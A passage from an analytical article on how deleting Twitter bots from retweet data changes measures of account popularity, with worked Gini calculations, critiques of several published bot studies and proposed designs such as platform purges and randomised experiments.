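| B (human) | 200 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| E (human) | 80 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| C (bot) | 65 | 10 | 55 | deleted |
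| D (bot) | 55 | 50 | 5 | deleted |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 740 |
| **Top account's share** | 60% | | 67.5% | 73% |
| **Gini** | 0.49 | | 0.585 | 0.44 |

Retweeter deletion raises A's share because bots made only 10 percent of A's retweets but 20 percent of all retweets. Full deletion raises it further because it also removes the 60 retweets that people gave to C and D.

To calculate the Gini coefficient, list the accounts from least to most popular and let xᵢ be the retweets of the i-th of n accounts:

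G = 2Σ(i · xᵢ) / (n · Σxᵢ) − (n + 1) / n

For the original counts, the sum of i · xᵢ is 55 + 130 + 240 + 800 + 3,000 = 4,225. G is therefore 8,450 / 5,000 − 1.2 = 0.49.

After full deletion, popularity is more concentrated by the top share but less concentrated by the Gini. The top share depends only on A's count and the total. The Gini compares every account with every other, so deleting C and D, the two least popular accounts, removes the widest gaps. The Gini also can't exceed (n − 1) / n for n accounts, so its maximum falls from 0.80 to 0.67 when five accounts become three. If C and D stay in the list with zero retweets, the Gini after full deletion is 0.66 instead of 0.44.

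Larger networks have the same problem, because most accounts receive no retweets and researchers differ on whether to include them. Adding five accounts that nobody retweeted to the original list would raise its Gini from 0.49 to 0.745 without changing any account's count.

Comparing the same accounts before and after removing the bots solves this problem. Among the three humans alone, A's share rises from 68 to 73 percent and the Gini coefficient from 0.39 to 0.44. Both measures now show that bots made popularity among these people look less concentrated than it was among human retweeters.

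Retweeter deletion leaves C, a bot, with 55 retweets and E, a human, with 50. C overtakes E because people retweeted it more. This is the only one of the ten pairs of accounts that changes order, and the Kendall correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. D loses 91 percent of its retweets, the largest loss in the table, but it was already last, so a rank correlation alone would not show the loss.

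#### Controls

Deleting data can change popularity whatever the source of the deleted retweets, so the results need comparing with other deletions of the same size:

| What the analyst deletes | Top account's share | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0.49 |
| The bots' 200 retweets | 67.5% | 0.585 |
| 200 random retweets, on average | 60% | 0.49 |
| 200 retweets by equally active humans, on average | 58% | 0.47 |

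The last row assumes that active humans choose accounts in the same proportions as other humans. Across random deletions, A's share would usually stay within 1.5 percentage points of 60 percent. C would overtake E in only about one random deletion in 200.

Deleting equally active humans tests whether automation or high activity explains the result. If this raised A's share as much as deleting the bots did, the cause would be high activity rather than automation. The analyst pairs each bot with a human who made about as many retweets, deletes the humans' retweets, and repeats this with different pairs. Some bots will have no match because few people retweet 500 times a day. The analyst should keep those bots' retweets in the data for both deletions.

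Full deletion needs a different control, in which the analyst deletes the same number of accounts at random. This removes more retweets than one might expect, because a retweet disappears if either of its accounts does. Deleting a fraction p of the accounts at random removes on average

1 − (1 − p)²

of the retweets, or 19 percent when p is 10 percent.

### Deletion in the reconstructed tables

As the previous section showed, retweeter deletion lowers bots' share of popularity from 60 to 33 percent in Gilani and colleagues' sample and from 5 to just under 4 percent in the Catalan data. The Catalan figure assumes that 3 percent of interactions went from humans to bots and 2 percent from bots to bots, as *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) also reports. Deleting the same number of interactions at random would leave bots' share unchanged on average in both datasets, so the falls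 aren't due to having less data.

Full deletion leaves only interactions between humans, which are 24 percent of the retweets in the 2016 sample, 76 percent of the interactions in the Catalan data and about 12 percent in the Black Lives Matter network of June 2020. In the Black Lives Matter network, many people would have only a few retweets left, so much of their ranking would be due to chance.

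### Graphs drawn without bots

In their 2017 report, Gilani and colleagues graphed the interactions around accounts with over 9 million followers, then graphed them again without the bots. The remaining interactions were substantial but notably fewer. From this, the researchers concluded that popular bots owe their status to other bots.

The comparison can't show where bots' popularity comes from, because deleting any group of accounts also deletes its interactions. A test of that would keep the bots as authors and delete only their retweets. The retweet ratios in the same report are better evidence, since they imply that other bots supplied about 80 percent of the retweets that bots received.

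Gilani and colleagues also simulated how content spreads and found that bots took part in 54.59 percent of information flows. This is less than chance would predict. Bots were 43 percent of the labelled accounts, so if each flow had joined two of those accounts at random, 68 percent of flows would have involved a bot.

In its section "What Happens If Bots Disappear?", the 2019 paper repeats the exercise with retweets and quotes. Gilani and colleagues describe two separate clusters around the most followed accounts, one of bots and one of humans, with some ties between them. They conclude that each group is tightly connected internally, but the mean degree (average number of ties) is only 1.18 for bots and 1.176 for humans. If this counts each tie once, it is close to what a set of separate stars would produce, in which nearly every account retweets a single celebrity or news organisation,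 and clusters made of such stars would not be tightly connected.

The graph for accounts with about 100,000 followers looks different. The mean degree is 4.025 for bots and 2.164 for humans, and without the bots the human part is only loosely connected. Gilani and colleagues conclude that bots hold this part of the network together and pass content between humans. Their evidence is that the remaining network has many more weakly connected components than strongly connected ones. A weakly connected component is a group of accounts joined by ties in any direction, while in a strongly connected one every account can reach every other by following the direction of the ties. Every weakly connected component contains at least one strongly connected one, even if it is a single account, so there can be more weakly connected components only if they didn't count single accounts. Strongly connected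 groups of several accounts are rare in any retweet network because they require accounts to retweet each other in a loop.

Deleting so many central accounts would also be expected to leave a loosely connected network. The researchers labelled 707 bots and 740 humans in this follower range and included everyone who interacted with them, so removing the bots deletes nearly half of the accounts the network was built around. A fair control would delete 707 of the humans and check whether the bots' part of the network held together any better. Without that control, the graphs show that these bots had many ties, but not that people depended on them more than on similarly popular humans.

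### Disconnecting accounts in order

Shao and colleagues measured how removing accounts affected the retweets that linked to unreliable news sites. Their network covered 16 May to 7 November 2016 and had 630,368 accounts and 2,236,041 ties, weighted by the number of retweets. They disconnected accounts one at a time and tracked how many retweets and how many different articles remained. They tried three orders, starting with the accounts that had the highest bot scores, those that retweeted most, or those that others retweeted most.

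Removing the most retweeted accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, had the largest effect. Removing accounts by bot score was the second-best way to reduce the number of articles, ahead of removing the most active retweeters.

Part of this result follows from the design. Twitter's data attribute each retweet to one original author, so deleting the most retweeted authors necessarily removes retweets quickly. The result for articles is more informative about bots. In a random sample, the 6 percent of accounts labelled as bots had shared 34 percent of the articles. Deleting the bots would completely remove any articles that only they had shared.

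Removing accounts by bot score was also effective at reducing the total number of retweets, but only after Shao and colleagues had disconnected more than 10 percent of the accounts, or over 63,000. If the network had the same 6 percent share of bots as the sample, it would contain only about 38,000 bots. The procedure would by then have removed all the bots and started removing accounts classed as human under the researchers' cut-off of 0.5. The result therefore can't show how deleting only the bots would affect the total.

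The design has no random control, and it measures retweet volume, not account rank. But because the most retweeted accounts were mostly human, deleting bots would probably have left most of the top accounts in place.

*The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* examined tweets about Iran's 2021 presidential election and used Botometer to estimate the probability that each account was fully automated. The most retweeted 1 percent of accounts averaged 0.81 in the community that supported the election and 0.78 in the one that opposed it. If those scores are right, deleting all likely bots would remove most of the top accounts on both sides. But the scores need checking by hand because Botometer can be unreliable outside English.

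### Three nested networks

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues did the opposite, starting with humans and adding bots. They collected 39.3 million retweets about Spain's general election of November 2019, using 46 political hashtags, and analysed a random fifth of them. They scored the accounts with BotometerLite and labelled the 70 percent with the lowest scores likely humans, the next 20 percent likely semi-bots and the top 10 percent likely bots. The share of likely bots was therefore 10 percent by definition, regardless of how many bots there really were. The lowest score in the "likely bot" group was only 0.37.

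| Network | Accounts | Ties | Ties per account | Retweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely humans | 709,212 | 2,407,485 | 3.40 | 4.46 |
| Plus likely semi-bots | 918,048 | 3,742,115 | 4.08 | 5.39 |
| Plus likely bots | 1,027,305 | 4,313,219 | 4.20 | 5.54 |

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues conclude that the two automated groups distort the network, because adding them increases the number of ties faster than the number of accounts. But this happens whenever researchers add accounts to part of a network, since each new account can have ties to those already there. The likely humans, who made up 69 percent of all the accounts, had 3.4 ties each among themselves, more than the roughly 2.9 expected in a random group of that size.

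The researchers also compared removing accounts in order of bot score with removing accounts at random. The largest connected part of the network shrank about equally in both cases, which suggests that bots did not hold it together. This result contradicts Gilani and colleagues' interpretation of their graphs, and is better evidence because the random removal serves as a control.

They also report that removing the likely bots, which made up 10 percent of accounts, cut the total number of retweets by 40 percent. The nested networks don't support this. Multiplying the accounts by the retweets per account gives 5.69 million retweets with the likely bots and 4.95 million without them, a fall of 13 percent. Deleting the same number of accounts at random would remove about 20 percent of retweets.

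The difference probably comes from 270,670 accounts that had no score because Twitter had suspended them or their owners had made them private. The nested networks leave these accounts out, but the full sample has 7.87 million retweets. The likely humans' 3.16 million are 40 percent of that total, the same share that Pastor-Galindo and colleagues report. The semi-bots account for another 23 percent, which leaves 37 percent for the likely bots and the unscored accounts together. The reported 40 percent therefore seems to be a share of a total that includes the unscored accounts' retweets. Many of the suspended accounts may have been bots, so the true effect could be anywhere between the two figures.

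The paper is also unclear about which accounts were popular. It defines a tie as pointing from the retweeter to the retweeted account, but then interprets incoming ties as a measure of how much an account retweets. The tenth of accounts with the lowest bot scores had about 20 incoming ties each, while the rest had two or three. The most human-looking accounts were therefore the most retweeted under the paper's definition, but the most active retweeters under its interpretation.

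### Verified accounts and news outlets

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, tested whether bots explained which news outlets were popular, without deleting any accounts. They collected tweets on the 2017 Catalan referendum by about 630,000 users and on the 2018 French yellow vest protests by about 880,000. About four in ten accounts in each dataset were unverified bots. Fewer than 1 percent were verified accounts that behaved like bots, mostly news organisations, journalists and public figures. The study classed these separately as "media".

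A null model that shuffled the labels among accounts gave the expected number of retweets. Bots retweeted more than expected, but they did not receive more retweets than expected. The media accounts received many more. This remained true after controlling for followers, accounts followed and retweets made, and with those controls bots were slightly more central than ordinary humans.

Deleting all bots removes the most retweeted group in both events if a study counts the media accounts as bots, but not if it counts only unverified bots.

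González-Bailón and De Domenico then compared news outlets' popularity on Twitter with their audiences on the web. They matched 126 French and 73 Spanish outlets to Twitter accounts and found that those with the largest web audiences were often not the most retweeted. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web had more bots among their retweeters, but not a larger fraction, because they had more retweeters of every kind. If bots had caused the mismatch, the fraction should have been larger.

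This tests the bot-sourced share, although it counts retweeting accounts instead of retweets. It implies that deleting the bots would lower the outlets' counts without systematically bringing the Twitter ranking closer to the web ranking. An outlet could still fall in the ranking if bots retweeted it unusually often or if its count was close to a rival's.

A similar argument applies to the well-known 2018 study of true and false news on Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. They removed bots from the retweet cascades, and false stories still spread further than true ones. According to González-Bailón and De Domenico's summary, bots had sped up both kinds, but humans were more likely to spread the false ones. Removing bots therefore reduced the spread of both kinds without eliminating the difference.

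Shao and colleagues point out that this study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, a small part of what unreliable sites publish. They also say it did not consider bots resharing links that humans had posted first. The two studies are compatible, since bots can supply many of the retweets of unreliable sites' articles without being the reason false stories outperform true ones.

### Why deletion is not a forecast

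Deleting the bots shows what the recorded counts would be without their retweets, but not what would have happened if the bots had never been there.

One reason is that people's retweets stay in the data even when a bot prompted them. Shao and colleagues found that bots were especially common among the accounts that shared a viral article in the first few seconds after it appeared. These bots could have influenced everyone who came later, although some of the early accounts may have been automated feeds that post every new article.

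Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *#DebateNight*, tried to estimate this influence among 1.5 million users who tweeted about the first US presidential debate of 2016. Their model considers every path that a series of retweets could have taken, based on the timing of the tweets and features of the users, and gives each account credit for later retweets. Bots were estimated to be 2.5 times as influential as humans. A removal test would have a larger effect if it deleted the retweets credited to bots as well as the bots' own. But the model assumes that later retweeters found the post through earlier retweeters.

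Bot operators can also replace deleted accounts. *Brexit and bots* found that many of the bots active on 11 December 2019, the day before the vote, had not appeared in the data before 6 December. These new bots usually retweeted only once. An operator who spreads retweets over many new accounts this way would lose little if any one were suspended. New bots can also become well connected quickly. Luceri and colleagues found some recently created bots in the most central part of the retweet network around the 2018 US midterm elections.

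Removing bots from the data also doesn't account for how recommendation systems respond to them. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón said further studies would have to check whether bots had more effect by hijacking hashtags or manipulating how content is ranked. A bot's retweet could raise a post in people's feeds even if nobody saw the retweet itself.

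#### Bots and the ties between activists

The effects described so far suggest that deleting bots understates how much they helped popular accounts. Bots may also have reduced the number of retweets that people gave each other, and deleting the bots cannot restore those retweets.

Li and colleagues tested this on the core of the Black Lives Matter network. They recorded the same accounts' interactions on 1 and 2 May 2020 (before George Floyd's death), 7 and 8 June (the peak of the protests), and 1 and 2 September. For 3,291 people active in all three periods, they measured clustering, the fraction of a person's human contacts who also had ties to each other. They compared the change in clustering from June to September with the number of ties those contacts had with bots in June. They left out the person's own ties with bots because people choose those themselves.

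Clustering rose on average for people whose contacts had no ties with bots, and it fell more or rose less for people whose contacts had more ties with bots. The researchers found the same pattern in roughly 650 tightly knit communities, where more ties between bots and humans in June went with a larger fall in the density of human ties. The results held with bot cut-offs of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, and when the researchers counted only interactions about Black Lives Matter in all three periods.

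Many people shared contacts, so they were not independent observations, and correcting for this weakens the evidence for individuals. The corrected coefficient was −0.040, only about twice its standard error of 0.019. The association also depended on whether people had supported the movement before the peak. In the corrected model, the coefficient was about −0.065 for supporters and +0.125 for everyone else, so more exposure to bots went with higher clustering among people who were neutral or opposed.

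The study is observational, so bots may not have caused the change. A busy, close-knit group at the height of the protests might have attracted more bots and also had more room to decline once attention faded. The controls include people's clustering in May but not in June, so they don't fully account for this. People can also leave a conversation for reasons unrelated to bots.

If bots did weaken these ties, some activists would have received more retweets from each other in September without the bots. Deleting the bots from the September data would not add those retweets.

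### Platform purges

When a platform suspends many bots at once, researchers can compare popularity before and after a real removal. In *Fake It ‘Til You Make It*, Castanho Silva and Proksch (2020) tracked the follower counts of members of every national parliament in the EU across Twitter's July 2018 purge. Wells, in *Fake Followers for Real Popularity*, describes the purge as the largest the company had announced up to then. Politicians had no say in when or how Twitter removed the accounts, so they couldn't have prepared for it.

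The losses were concentrated among radical-right politicians, especially those who spoke strongly against the EU. Castanho Silva and Proksch take this as evidence that the radical right benefits more from malicious bots than other party families do. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* also concludes that fake followers brought these politicians unwarranted attention because the media use Twitter to judge popularity.

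The purge shows who had more followers that Twitter considered fake, but not whether those followers brought any human attention. Politicians can also acquire fake followers without buying them, for example if bots follow many accounts to look like ordinary users. The result also depends on which accounts Twitter chose to remove. In a 2022 correction, Castanho Silva and Proksch reported that their models used random effects for party and country, not fixed effects as the article had stated. Random effects require the stronger assumption that unmeasured differences between parties and countries are unrelated to the factors in the model.

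*Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024), a preliminary draft, examines a change to Twitter's API in November 2022 that made bots harder to run, and so could remove bots as a purge does. Among 382 members of the US Congress, only those whose tweets had attracted a lot of bot activity lost a substantial number of followers. Some people were also leaving Twitter at the time, shortly after Musk bought it, so some of the lost followers may have been people rather than bots. Singh uses placebo comparisons to test whether something other than the API change explains the decline.

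Both studies measure followers. Retweets would be more useful for testing how bots affect popularity, because people's retweets can continue to change after the bots are removed.

### Better designs

A researcher can estimate how many human retweets bots prompted by comparing people's retweets before and after a platform suspends the bots. Suppose account E receives 80 retweets a month, 30 from bots and 50 from people, while a similar account receives 50 from people and none from bots. In the month after the suspension, people retweet E 35 times and the other account 50 times. The bots were therefore responsible for about 45 of E's 80 retweets, the 30 they made and the 15 they prompted. Deleting the bots from the recorded data would have removed only the 30 they made.

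This design needs many such pairs, because any single account's popularity can change for other reasons. The popularity of the paired accounts must have followed similar trends for several months before the purge. The researcher should also count only retweets by people who kept their accounts throughout. Otherwise, people whom the platform suspended by mistake would look like people who had lost interest.

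A platform could get even stronger evidence from an experiment that hides bots' retweets from a random half of its users and leaves them out of the counts those users see. The two halves would still affect each other, since someone who sees a bot's retweet may pass the post on to someone in the other half. This would make the bots' effect look smaller than it is, so the platform should randomly assign whole communities instead of individual users.

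Outside researchers could instead randomise posts, by recruiting authors who agree to take part and having openly labelled bots retweet a random half of their posts. The difference in human retweets between the two halves would be the bots' indirect effect. The experiment would have to be large because retweet counts vary so much. If posts receive an average of 10 human retweets with a standard deviation of 20, an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 11 would require about 6,300 posts in each half.

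A researcher who has only recorded data can still calculate a range for the bots' effect. For the minimum, the researcher assumes that bots prompted nobody and deletes only the bots' own retweets. For the maximum, the researcher assumes that bots prompted everyone who retweeted a post after a bot did, and deletes those people's retweets too. If 20 of E's 50 human retweets came after a bot had retweeted the same post, E would have had between 30 and 50 retweets without bots. The range would be much wider for popular posts, which bots often retweet early. Even the maximum leaves out people who follow E because of something a bot retweeted months before.
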